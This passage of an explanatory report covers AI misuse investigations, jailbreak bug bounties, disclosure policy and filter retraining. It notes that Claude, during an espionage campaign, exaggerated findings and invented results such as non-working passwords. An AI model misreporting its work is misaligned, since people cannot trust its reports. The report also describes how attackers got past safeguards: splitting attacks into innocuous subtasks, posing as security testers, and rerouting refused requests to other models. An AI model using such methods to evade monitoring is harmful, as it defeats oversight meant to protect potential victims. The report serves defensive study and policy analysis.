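- universal jailbreaks for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that anyone can find online
- black markets that sell jailbreaks
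- leaked API keys, above all those of organisations that Anthropic has exempted from its filters.

Black markets also show how much a universal jailbreak sells for. If that is more than the bounty programme pays, people who find one have a reason to sell it instead of reporting it, and Anthropic says it may then raise its rewards. When Anthropic learns of a change that could seriously weaken its case for the safeguards, a designated executive has to investigate and act within 30 days.

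Contractors can only find what somebody advertises or discusses, so they miss a jailbreak that its discoverer keeps secret.

Stolen keys have since become a common route into the models. Anthropic reports that in 2026 a French-speaking hacktivist used only stolen keys to attack European political parties and media for a month, and mixed his requests with those of the keys' legitimate owners. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The thieves took these keys from customers, and Anthropic says nobody broke into its own systems.

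Another group wanted access to an unreleased Claude model. It stole keys from one AI company, then attacked about thirty more in roughly four days. Anthropic says every attempt to reach the model failed, but the case supports its decision to monitor partners and customers with special access as well as its own servers.

Some leads come from people who are not under contract. Anthropic found a Russian-run propaganda operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic after a tip from the investigative group All Eyes on Wagner. The group had already looked into the station, and it independently confirmed who was involved.

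### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign run through Claude Code, its programming tool. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002. The attackers targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that they broke into a handful (*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, 2025).

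The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defences. Their software divided each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to separate copies of the model. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and no copy had the wider context. A classifier that judged the tasks one by one would have lacked that context too.

Anthropic says it eventually detected the campaign because the attack was sustained, but it does not specify which signal came first or how long the campaign had been running by then. Its later analysis describes two features that no single request would have revealed. At the peak, the attackers made thousands of requests, several per second, which is too fast for a person. They also fed in far more data than they got back as text, which suggested that Claude was sorting through stolen files rather than explaining things to a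 human reader.

During the ten-day investigation, Anthropic closed accounts as it found them, told affected organisations where it thought this appropriate, and worked with the authorities. Closing each account immediately limits the damage but may warn the attackers before the company has found their other accounts. A ban also doesn't remove the attackers' access to a victim's network. Anthropic found signs that the group had already passed its access to other teams, who could carry on without Claude.

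The 80 to 90% automation figure that Bengio and colleagues cite is Anthropic's estimate for this campaign. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. People chose the targets and decided when to use stolen passwords and which data to take. Claude slowed them down by exaggerating what it had found and sometimes inventing results, such as passwords that did not work.

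### What outside experts doubted

Many security specialists were unimpressed, mainly because Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as the addresses of an attacker's servers, that other organisations can look for in their own systems. One consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* made this complaint and added that Anthropic had given no hint of how it identified the attackers. According to Digitpatrox, BleepingComputer asked for technical details and got no answer. Digitpatrox also quotes the researcher Daniel Card calling the report "marketing guff".

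Others accepted that AI had done much of the work but thought Anthropic had played down the human role, according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*.

The complaint about missing indicators is the stronger one. Without them, outsiders could not check the attribution to China or the 80 to 90% figure, and defenders could not find out whether they had been targeted. The dispute over automation is partly about whether to count steps or decisions. Claude carried out most of the steps, but people made most of the decisions about whom to attack and what to steal. Anthropic's report includes both facts, though its summary emphasizes the first far more.

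Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, later compared the campaign with 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They classified each account's activity using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques, while the median account used 16. But several accounts they considered low-risk used more than 30, so counting techniques would not have singled out the most serious case. They concluded that the group differed in how it linked its steps into an attack that mostly ran by itself.

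They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. Security teams traditionally multiply the components of risk:

risk = threat × vulnerability × impact

Guru and colleagues score each case by adding the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. If they multiplied these components instead, a zero in any one would make the whole score zero. That would hide cases the company wants to catch early, such as an account whose owner has written working malware but has no known victim, where the impact appears to be zero. As a result, the score ranks cases by how much attention they deserve and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

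GTG-1002 scored 100. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Attackers may have become more dangerous, but the researchers acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. The sample also includes only accounts that Anthropic caught and for which the researchers had enough detail.

### Cases from OpenAI and Google

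OpenAI's published cases show how much people reveal when they use a chatbot for office work. The company's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that used invented personas of Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. The operators asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage their activity on several social media sites. They also had it write and polish their work reports, which disclosed some of their security precautions. A request to tidy up a work report offers no grounds for a filter to block it, but the report gives investigators the operators' own description of the operation.

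In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that a criminal group had planned a mass attack with a zero-day exploit, code that takes advantage of a flaw unknown to the software's maker. Google believes the criminals developed the exploit with AI, the first such case it has identified, but does not believe they used its own model, Gemini, according to beSpacific's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*. Google says its discovery of the plan may have prevented the attack.

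If that is right, no filter or monitor on Gemini could have caught them. Google's group also uses its own research and the work of Mandiant, a Google business that investigates break-ins for clients. An AI company without such a business sees much less of what attackers do with other companies' models.

### How findings reach the other layers

An investigation that ends with a ban stops one user. To stop others from doing the same thing, the company has to use what it learned to update its other safeguards.

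Anthropic uses what its investigations find to retrain its filters. After the GTG-1002 investigation, it improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began prototyping a system to detect automated attacks earlier. Guru and colleagues report that the study of 832 accounts led Anthropic to extend its classifiers and probes to the techniques that the highest-risk attackers used most. They are also developing signals for chains of actions that a model carries out by itself, which the standard catalogue of techniques does not yet include.

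Other findings have led to new rules on who gets access. Anthropic can now require proof of identity from accounts that seem to be reselling Claude or operating from unsupported countries, and it bans those that do not provide it. Its biology classifier had let through most of the work in the toxin cases by design, because it is meant to keep novices away from known weapons with catastrophic potential. The company concluded from these cases that no classifier can reliably infer an expert's intent from technical questions, and that the only safe way to offer its models' most advanced biological abilities is through trusted access.

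Findings can also help other organisations. The September 2026 report lists domains, network addresses and other indicators for several of its cases, which partly answers the previous year's critics. One of these cases, a Russian espionage campaign that reached its targets partly through hotel Wi-Fi, overlaps with a method Microsoft had described in July, so another company's findings support part of the account.

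Sharing threat intelligence among AI companies is useful because attackers often use several models. OpenAI notes in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that threat activity is seldom confined to one platform. The dating-app studio used Claude for conversation, another model to suggest replies to its human workers, and a third to produce pictures, so each provider saw only its own part of the operation.

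Members of the Frontier Model Forum have an agreement to share information, but the published cases contain little about how they use it. In the dating-app case, Anthropic contacted the other providers directly. It also gave Apple and Google details that could help them find the apps in their stores. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether a user banned by one company can move to another, because there is no public record of what companies share or how quickly.

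### A blocked request and the network behind it

In May 2026, Anthropic's biology filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed experiments that could make a virus more dangerous, at a military research institute. As far as Anthropic could tell, the filter had stopped every exchange on the subject, but the company investigated anyway because of the combination of topic and institution.

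It found that the request would normally have passed through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Claude is not available. The platform disguised where its traffic came from. When Claude refused a request, the software could send it to a competitor's model instead. It also connected through a service with zero data retention, which means the service does not keep the content of conversations.

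Anthropic closed all the accounts it had linked to the platform and told other AI companies and governments. The operator returned within days, and within weeks he was developing the platform further using ordinary subscriptions registered under new identities. His customers continued to reach Claude through partners with zero data retention. Claude later helped edit papers from the same virus research.

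### Retention and privacy

Offline monitoring requires stored data. Under zero data retention, a filter can still block a request as it passes, but nobody can go back later to look for a pattern. Anthropic now argues that safe access to advanced biological abilities requires at least some retention.

Customers have good reasons to want their conversations not to be stored. A law firm or hospital may handle information that it must not leave with a supplier, and a large store of private conversations is worth stealing. Anthropic said in 2025 that retention and privacy rules limited its monitoring, so some traffic had less protection against misuse from the start.

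Monitoring also means examining the activity of many people who have done nothing wrong. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Summaries and topic groups reduce the amount staff must read, but if a case looks suspicious, someone eventually has to read the conversations.

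### Attackers who finish early or come back

Some of the ShinyHunters intrusions took only hours. In one, the attackers went from a single stolen password-like token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A review the next day could help identify the attackers and warn other targets, but the attackers would already have the data.

Attackers can also replace the accounts they lose. In 2026 Anthropic accused people linked to the Chinese company Alibaba of using fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities on a large scale. After Anthropic closed one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic soon moved to a second pool. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) likewise describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that returned. The number of closed accounts is therefore a poor measure of success. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind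 suspicious accounts and act against all of its accounts together.

Bans and filters can also push people towards less protected models. A bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages over several weeks with two of Anthropic's weaker models, which lacked its stricter biology filters. Anthropic estimates that they mostly gave him clerical help. That is a partial success, because a stronger model could have helped him more. Such a switch is less reassuring when the alternative is just as capable. According to Anthropic, staff at the Chinese developer Zhipu gave up trying to copy the cyber abilities of Claude Fable and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, because they thought those had weaker safeguards.

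### Companies reporting on themselves

Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies describing their own products. They hold the records and choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its September 2026 report covers the most notable and novel cases, not typical misuse, so readers can't use it to estimate how common misuse is. The company also has a commercial interest in some of the conclusions, especially where it accuses competitors of copying its models.

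The report found no misuse of Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one case of copying. Anthropic points to the stronger safeguards on these models. But attackers also had much less opportunity to misuse them, because Fable had been on the market only since June, with an interruption, and Mythos was never open to the public. Some attackers may also have succeeded unnoticed. Anthropic cannot rule this out from its own records, and outsiders have few ways to check, apart from researchers who attack the models themselves.

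## What do bug bounties find, and what do their terms leave out?

Software companies have long paid bounties for security flaws, and Anthropic and OpenAI now pay bounties for jailbreaks. Most of these jailbreak programmes admit only people the company has approved and require them to keep their findings secret.

### How a jailbreak differs from a software flaw

A software flaw is usually a specific mistake that an engineer can correct. For example, if a researcher shows that certain steps open another user's account, an engineer can change the code so that those steps stop working. Jailbreaks are harder to fix, because blocking one wording may leave many similar ones that still work. OpenAI's earlier bounty rules, on the platform Bugcrowd, excluded jailbreaks on the grounds that safety problems in a model are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed".

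A company that pays for jailbreaks has to define success in advance. It writes a set of harmful questions and checks how many a jailbreak gets the model to answer. OpenAI (2025) set ten questions about biology and chemistry in its bounty for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer. The main prize was for a single prompt that got the agent to answer all ten, starting from a new chat.

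The company also has to decide whether a reply answers the question, since a jailbroken model may write a page that sounds expert but contains little of use. Anthropic does this by scoring the reply against a helpful-only model's answers. In the 2025 public challenge, the pass marks ranged from 42% to 91% of the helpful-only model's average score, so a pass could mean a nearly complete answer to one question and less than half an answer to another.

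Bounties pay more for jailbreaks that work on more questions because a weapons project needs many answers. Suppose it needs 30, and a jailbreak's success on each question is independent of the others. A jailbreak that works on 90% of questions has a 4% chance of answering all 30 (0.9³⁰), while one that works on 99% has a 74% chance. A real attacker could rephrase a question or look up a missing answer, so the difference would be smaller in practice, but a jailbreak that sometimes fails is still much less useful to him than one that almost never does.

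### Anthropic's programmes since 2024

In the summer of 2024 Anthropic expanded its private bug bounty programme on HackerOne, a company that runs bounties for others. HackerOne's *Anthropic Expands Their Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* describes a programme in which invited security and safety researchers search for universal jailbreaks.

In May 2025 Anthropic (2025) offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of its unreleased filters. Participants attacked the filters on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic kept the programme invitation-only so that it could respond to submissions promptly. After that round, participants moved on to the filters protecting the new Claude Opus 4. Anthropic also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks that people had seen on social media or forums, which made the bounty a source of threat intelligence too.

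The programme is now permanent. Under the March 2026 terms of Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), accepted participants can report at any time and earn up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that extracts detailed answers about biological threats. They get free access to a copy of the latest model with the filters used in its public version. This makes the results more relevant than those from tests of a prototype, though Anthropic still runs occasional rounds on filters it hopes to launch.

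In July 2026 Anthropic opened a separate HackerOne channel for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. It pays nothing, but anyone can use it.

### OpenAI's programmes since 2025

OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first prompt to clear all ten questions on ChatGPT agent, and $10,000 to the first team to do so with several prompts. It could also make smaller awards for partial success. A month later, OpenAI (2025) offered the same prizes for GPT-5 but also required that the prompt not trigger moderation. This made the test more like real misuse, where an attacker also has to avoid detection.

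OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the challenge to five questions but kept the top prize at $25,000. VPN Central's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5 Bio Bug Bounty to Test Universal Jailbreak Risks* (2026) reports that only GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop, a version of OpenAI's programming tool, was in scope. Testing was due to run for three months, from April to July.

In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned this into a permanent private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000. From the end of that month the programme covered only GPT-5.6, and OpenAI said it would tell participants about later changes.

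OpenAI (2026) also launched a public Safety Bug Bounty in March. It excludes jailbreaks but pays for problems such as text on a web page that takes over another user's AI agent and makes it leak private information, provided the attack works at least half the time. It also pays for ways to get around account bans or the controls that stop automated use. Those reports help against misuse because they show whether a banned attacker can come back. OpenAI may reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have a specific fix.

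| Programme | Top reward | What participants look for | Who can take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | $25,000 | Universal jailbreak of unreleased filters for CBRN weapons | Invited researchers |
| OpenAI, July and August 2025 | $25,000 | One prompt that answers ten biology and chemistry questions | Vetted researchers under a non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | $35,000 | New universal jailbreak that gives detailed biological answers | Accepted applicants under a non-disclosure agreement |
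| OpenAI, April 2026 | $25,000 | One prompt that answers five biology questions | Vetted researchers under a non-disclosure agreement |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | $50,000 | Universal jailbreak of a set biology challenge | Accepted applicants under a non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | None | Cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 | Anyone |

### What the companies have published about the results

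Anthropic said in May 2025 that its bug bounty and other red-teaming had found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and that it had a fix for each.

OpenAI has disclosed less. When it made its biology bounty permanent, it did not say how many people had taken part in the earlier rounds or whether anyone had won the main prize. Participants cannot disclose this information either, because their agreements cover everything they find.

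A bounty that nobody wins is weak evidence that a filter is secure. The best attackers may not have applied, or may have given up early. In Anthropic's tests of its newer filters, experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks even though its participants had found none.

### What a universal jailbreak is worth

In its May 2025 report Anthropic put rewards at $1,500 to $26,000, depending on how universal a jailbreak was and how good its answers were. It calculated that a skilled person who needed 50 hours to find a top-quality one would earn

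$26,000 / 50 hours = $520 per hour

Only successful researchers earn this, and most attempts fail. If one 50-hour attempt in ten succeeded, the average would be $52 per hour, or less if some jailbreaks won less than the top reward. A researcher can also lose the payment to someone faster, because OpenAI reserved its main 2025 prizes for the first finder and Anthropic pays only for novel jailbreaks.

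At 50 hours, the 2026 rewards would come to $700 an hour at Anthropic and $1,000 at OpenAI. The real rates may well be lower, because the filters have improved since Anthropic made its estimate.

OpenAI now pays a base reward of up to $30,000 for a critical software flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). An exceptional flaw can earn $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses. A universal biology jailbreak therefore pays more than most critical software flaws but much less than an exceptional one can earn.

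Anthropic's main economic worry is that a black market might pay more than a bounty for a jailbreak. A seller there could also sell the same jailbreak several times, while a bounty pays only once. But any buyer could report the jailbreak to collect the bounty, after which Anthropic would block it and the other buyers would have wasted their money. Anthropic therefore expects a jailbreak to stay secret only if the seller deals with a few trusted customers. Someone trying to make a weapon would have to be one of them, and buying the jailbreak would add to the risk of being caught.

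That argument is reasonable for a jailbreak sold widely, but less reassuring for one sold privately to a single wealthy buyer. Anthropic's report does not include jailbreak prices, so outsiders cannot tell whether $26,000 was enough. Anthropic has said that if too few people take part, it might pay more, recruit more researchers or reorganise the programme.

Higher rewards would do little to attract people who object to a bounty's conditions. When OpenAI announced its GPT-5.5 bounty, most commenters on the technology forum Hacker News were critical. They complained that participants had to stay silent even if OpenAI rejected their submission, and that people outside the programme had no responsible way to report anything.

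### Researchers with nowhere to report

These complaints are central to the most detailed criticism of the system, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at the AI safety non-profit MATS, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and governments. They argue that most companies have no proper channel for reporting jailbreaks, that the bounties silence participants indefinitely, and that companies grade the reports themselves. Both find jailbreaks professionally and would benefit from better terms, but they have also seen how companies treat reports.

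They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting flaws. SpaceXAI directs people to an email address instead. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with partly redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step help with a chemical weapon. He received only an automatic reply.

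The problem extends beyond the largest developers. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36% had no channel for reporting flaws of any kind. Only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-specific risks.

Researchers outside a bounty also lack a clear safe harbour, a company's promise not to punish people who look for flaws in good faith and follow its rules. Trying to extract weapons information breaks AI companies' usage policies, so a researcher who reports such a jailbreak admits to a violation. Many companies protect people who report ordinary security flaws, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that this protection may not apply where the rules exclude jailbreaks. A bounty solves this problem for the researchers it accepts. Anthropic, for instance, authorises its participants to attack only the model copy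 it gives them.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave sometimes had to approach employees they knew to get the right team to notice a finding. Gleave's organisation has many such contacts, but companies still dispute how serious its findings are, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards and do not guarantee that they will act.

### Secrecy after the fix

Anthropic's biology bounty forbids participants from revealing any jailbreak without its consent, even one it has already fixed. They may say only that the programme exists and that they belong to it. Anthropic may use, share or publish their submissions indefinitely. OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements cover all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

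Some secrecy is necessary. If a researcher publishes a working jailbreak before the company has blocked it, anyone can use it to extract dangerous information. Participants in Anthropic's programme also see a set of harmful questions that could help an attacker. A jailbreak may still be dangerous after the company blocks it, because it might work on another company's model or need only small changes to work again.

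But that last danger is also a reason to tell other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the agreements do not clearly allow participants to do so. If a jailbreak works on both Claude and ChatGPT, a researcher who reports it to Anthropic's bounty may have to leave OpenAI's users exposed unless Anthropic agrees to share it. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter about reporting security flaws, similarly describes universal jailbreaks as a problem for companies to coordinate on, rather than a bug in one company's product.

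Companies also have less reason to hide basic facts about a jailbreak prompt than to hide the prompt itself. A company could disclose that someone had found a universal jailbreak, how long it took to find and when it was fixed, without helping an attacker much. If companies withhold these facts, the public cannot tell how often the safeguards fail.

Anthropic already accepts more openness about flaws in its computer systems. It supports researchers' right to publish, asks only to coordinate the timing, and lets them report similar flaws to other companies. Its channel for Fable 5 has much the same terms and requires no non-disclosure agreement.

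Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains why Anthropic treats cyber jailbreaks so differently from biological ones. Anthropic opened the channel after a reported jailbreak led the US government to cut off access to Fable 5, so it had a strong reason to show that it handled such reports well. The timing supports this explanation but does not prove it. Anthropic may also consider biological information more dangerous to release, but that would not explain why participants cannot tell another developer what they found.

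### Why companies grade reports themselves

Anthropic decides at its "sole criteria and discretion" whether a biology jailbreak reveals enough to earn a reward, and it does not publish its grading rules. Grading submissions itself saves time, and the company has the helpful-only model needed for comparison. But it also has an incentive to grade low, because it then pays less in rewards and can keep saying that nobody has found a serious universal jailbreak.

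Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that companies use different standards, so one may treat as critical a finding that another gives little weight. They do not show that a company has deliberately graded a report too low, which would be hard to establish because of the programmes' secrecy. They propose that each company publish its rules in enough detail for an expert to apply them, and let an independent expert hear appeals. If the company overruled the expert, its leadership would have to approve the decision, and the company would include it in published totals.

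### Google's reason for excluding jailbreaks

Google says that a jailbreak disclosure programme is the wrong solution because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. It relies instead on the reporting tools in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools and found that a user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, or report it as illegal. Neither tool lets the user explain how a jailbreak works, and neither guarantees a response.

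The reason has some merit, because if the underlying weakness is how a model learns to refuse, no single patch will remove it. But a company can often block a particular jailbreak and its close variants long before it solves the general problem. Even if it couldn't, it would still need to know what attackers can do. OpenAI gave a similar reason for excluding jailbreaks from its bounty under earlier rules, then began paying for them in biology, where it could set a fixed challenge and the possible harm was great enough to justify the work.

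Companies may also stay silent because they fear lawsuits. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a company creates evidence for future negligence suits when it records its model's dangers. An unanswered email leaves less of a record than a graded report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have no direct evidence that this fear explains any particular company's silence.

### Embargoes and a clearinghouse

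The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute have supported bounties for jailbreaks, which they call safeguard bypasses. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they thought the new programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic could help keep safeguards effective after a model's release. Professional Security reports that they also suggested principles for programmes that pay for reports and for those that only receive them.

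Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the companies to replace indefinite silence with a limited embargo. A researcher would keep a finding private long enough for a fix, then publish a general description while keeping full prompts and harmful answers secret. During the embargo, the researcher could tell governments and other affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want programmes to run all year and cover more kinds of harm.

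Some outside testers already set their own disclosure rules. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* commits the research organisation to telling developers about universal jailbreaks before it tells the public, while preserving its freedom to publish.

In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearinghouse, an independent organisation that would receive a report once and deal with every company it affects. It would:

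- check who the researcher is and grade the jailbreak by a common standard, with help from outside specialists
- tell all affected companies and the relevant authorities at the same time
- pay a reward from money the companies provide, and help the researcher publish after the embargo
- publish how many jailbreaks people find in each model, how serious they are and how long the fixes take.

Their model is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has handled reports of software flaws since 1988. When a flaw affects several companies, CERT/CC helps them coordinate repairs and agree on when to publish, and no single company can suppress the finding forever.

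Jailbreaks would be harder to handle this way. An embargo works best when everyone can see that a repair is complete, but a filter that stops the reported prompt may still miss a variation, so someone would have to decide when the fix was good enough. For open-weight models, there may be no repair to wait for. A clearinghouse would also be attractive to thieves because it would hold working jailbreaks for many companies in one place.

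A partial version already exists in FLARE-AI, a free tool that researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and other universities released in July 2026. It sends reports about AI flaws into CERT/CC's process, so researchers don't have to find the right contact at each company, but companies can still choose whether to respond.

Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, runs an intermediary called 0DIN, which pays researchers for finding flaws in many companies' AI systems and turns their findings into automated tests. Mozilla's *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it* announces the free release of 179 community tests and six drawn from the bounty. Businesses that pay for the managed service get nearly 500 more, based on techniques that 0DIN has not yet made public.

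This gives customers time to protect themselves, and 0DIN earns money from findings that a company's own bounty would keep secret. It also gives more people access to unpublished attacks, and 0DIN profits from knowing about them before the public does. The clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would not have that incentive, but it would depend on the AI companies to fund its bounties.

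0DIN said in 2026 that it already held 11 undisclosed jailbreaks of Fable 5 when another one made headlines. If so, one public report can be a poor guide to how many jailbreaks researchers know about. But 0DIN sells protection against jailbreaks, and the count doesn't measure how much any of them would help an attacker.

Companies can also share findings directly under the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, which covers flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found the agreement's use unclear. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists a progress update from February 2026, but in August Barton-Cooper and Gleave were still asking for public figures on how much members share.

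### Changes since August 2026

The clearest progress has been on grading how serious a jailbreak is. Kumari, in *Explained*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum has released the first version of a common method for doing this. The method applies to cybersecurity safeguards, so it does not settle how companies should grade the biological jailbreaks their bug bounties look for.

In November OpenAI raised its rewards for software flaws. The midpoint of its reward range for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average, and researchers it had paid in the previous 30 days received the difference between the old and new rewards. It also added larger bonuses for regular contributors and for reports with reliable steps for reproducing a flaw. These terms do not apply to jailbreaks. Neither the higher rewards nor the common grading method relaxes the non-disclosure agreements or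 gives researchers a way to report jailbreaks to Google, Meta or SpaceXAI.

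## How does a reported jailbreak become a fix, and how fast?

When a company learns of a new jailbreak, it can retrain its filters on imitations of the attack within hours. Releasing the retrained filters often takes days, and some flaws need a new design that takes months. Until the fix is live, anyone who knows the jailbreak can use it.

### From a report to a retrained filter

Someone first has to confirm that the jailbreak works. This is easiest for reports from Anthropic's bug bounty, because participants attack a monitored copy of the model. According to Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, the company can train on their attempts, and software scores how informative the model's answers are. A jailbreak found on a forum may be incomplete, so staff may have to reconstruct it before testing it.

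Staff then decide how urgent the fix is. In May 2025 Anthropic listed four considerations: how widely known the jailbreak is, how universal it is and how good the answers it produces are, what each possible fix would cost, and how much the fix would disrupt legitimate users. A universal jailbreak on a public website is therefore more urgent than one that gets a vague answer to a single question.

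Retraining a filter on one example would mostly teach it to recognise that example. A language model therefore writes hundreds of variations, each applying the same trick to a different harmful request, a step called jailbreak proliferation. Engineers retrain the filter on these variations together with harmless requests. Before release, they check that the new version stops the jailbreak, still stops older attacks, and doesn't block too many harmless requests.

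### The 2024 experiment behind the method

Peng, Michael and colleagues proposed this approach in *Rapid Response* (2024), after attackers had publicly broken some of the best available defences within hours of their release. They measured how well a filter could recover after being beaten, rather than trying to build one that nobody could beat.

Peng and colleagues used six known attack strategies against three models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and two smaller open-weight models. Meta's Llama Guard 2 filtered the inputs to all three. The defenders saw only a few successful examples of each strategy, and a language model tried 1,000 times to imitate them. The researchers then tested the updated defences on new attacks of the same kinds and on altered versions, which simulated an attacker modifying a jailbreak after a patch.

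Retraining the filter worked best of the five defences compared. With one example of each attack strategy to train on, it reduced the success rate by 99.6% for attacks of the same kinds and by 93.6% for altered versions. A simpler defence, which blocks text that matches certain patterns, also did well against the familiar attacks but much worse against the altered ones.

When the researchers retrained the filter only on repeated copies of the original examples, without any imitations, attacks still succeeded 12% of the time on average. The success rate was about 1.3% after 1,000 attempts at imitation per strategy. It was about 40% lower when the most capable model wrote the imitations than when the least capable one did, though it did not fall steadily across the models in between.

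Retraining barely increased refusals of harmless requests, partly because the researchers adjusted the filter's threshold to keep refusals constant, and partly because they trained the filter on conversations from the same collection they used to measure refusals.

Peng and colleagues chose the altered attacks in advance, so the experiment did not include attackers who studied the retrained filter for weaknesses. They warn that people who know how the method works might design attacks around it. They also assume that the company can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, which in practice depends on monitoring and outside reports.

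### Anthropic's test on later attacks

Anthropic tried the method on about 16,000 prompts from people who had attacked its first prototype filter. It divided the prompts by date, trained a classifier on imitations of the earlier half and tested it on the later half. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. Creating the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, and evaluating it took one to two hours.

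Splitting the attacks by date imitates real use better than a random split would, because a company always has to stop new attacks using examples of old ones. But both halves came from the same programme, in which people attacked the same prototype, so many later attacks probably resembled earlier ones. As in the 2024 experiment, nobody had the chance to attack the retrained classifier.

The patch also increased false positives. On one set of advanced biology questions, the classifier flagged 21.5% of the harmless ones, up from 17.9%. A company might accept one such increase, but not one every month. Anthropic thought it could probably reverse the increase by adding more examples of harmless advanced biology to the training data.

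A patch can reduce false positives if the new training data includes enough harmless requests that look like attacks. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this. It describes a system at the Chinese security company Sangfor that generates roughly as many harmless examples as harmful ones for each new threat. When the threat is a new disguise, the harmless examples use the disguise too. Sangfor's original filter wrongly blocked 67% of harmless requests written in one unfamiliar style because it treated the style as a sign of harm. After retraining for that style, it blocked 1.7% of them.

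### How well patches work against new attacks

Without updates, filters become less effective. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) tested a version of Llama Guard that blocked 72% of plainly worded unsafe requests but did substantially worse when the same requests were disguised in ways it had not been trained on. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) found that a filter trained on one month of data eventually stopped working because jailbreaks kept changing. They changed fairly slowly, though, so regular retraining should keep up with most of the changes.

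Sangfor updated its filter in six rounds between April and June 2026. Ming and colleagues scored the filter from 0 to 100, with missed attacks and blocked harmless requests both lowering the score. For three of the six threats, all three of which were new disguises, they also tested the filter on attacks that other researchers had published. The original filter scored between 71 and 82 on these, and the final version scored between 92 and 97. The patches had therefore taught the filter to recognise the disguises in general, not just the examples in Sangfor's own traffic.

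Patches did much less against other kinds of threat. For each of the last five threats, all the earlier patches together raised the filter's score by only 3 to 11 points. The patch aimed at that threat then added 11 to 74 points. Three of the five were new harmful subjects, such as help with gambling, where earlier patches were likely to help little. But earlier patches also raised the filter's scores on the other two threats, which were new disguises, by only 3 and 11 points.

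Anthropic is more optimistic about its own filters. In 2025 it said that defending against one category of jailbreak could also protect against entirely new ones, and in February 2026 it said that many of the jailbreaks it knew of exploited overlapping weaknesses. Its filters cover a narrower range of subjects than Sangfor's, so a patch for one jailbreak may well work better against others. The Sangfor figures are still a reason not to assume that a heavily patched filter will stop the next new technique.

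### Why release takes longer than training

Sangfor has published the most detailed timings.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Staff confirm the threat and collect at least 30 examples | about 2 hours |
| Language models write about 4,000 training examples | about 5 hours |
| Software checks the examples and selects the most useful | about 3 hours |
| Engineers' system retrains the filter | about 6 hours |
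| Extra corrective training, needed in two of six rounds | about 8 hours |

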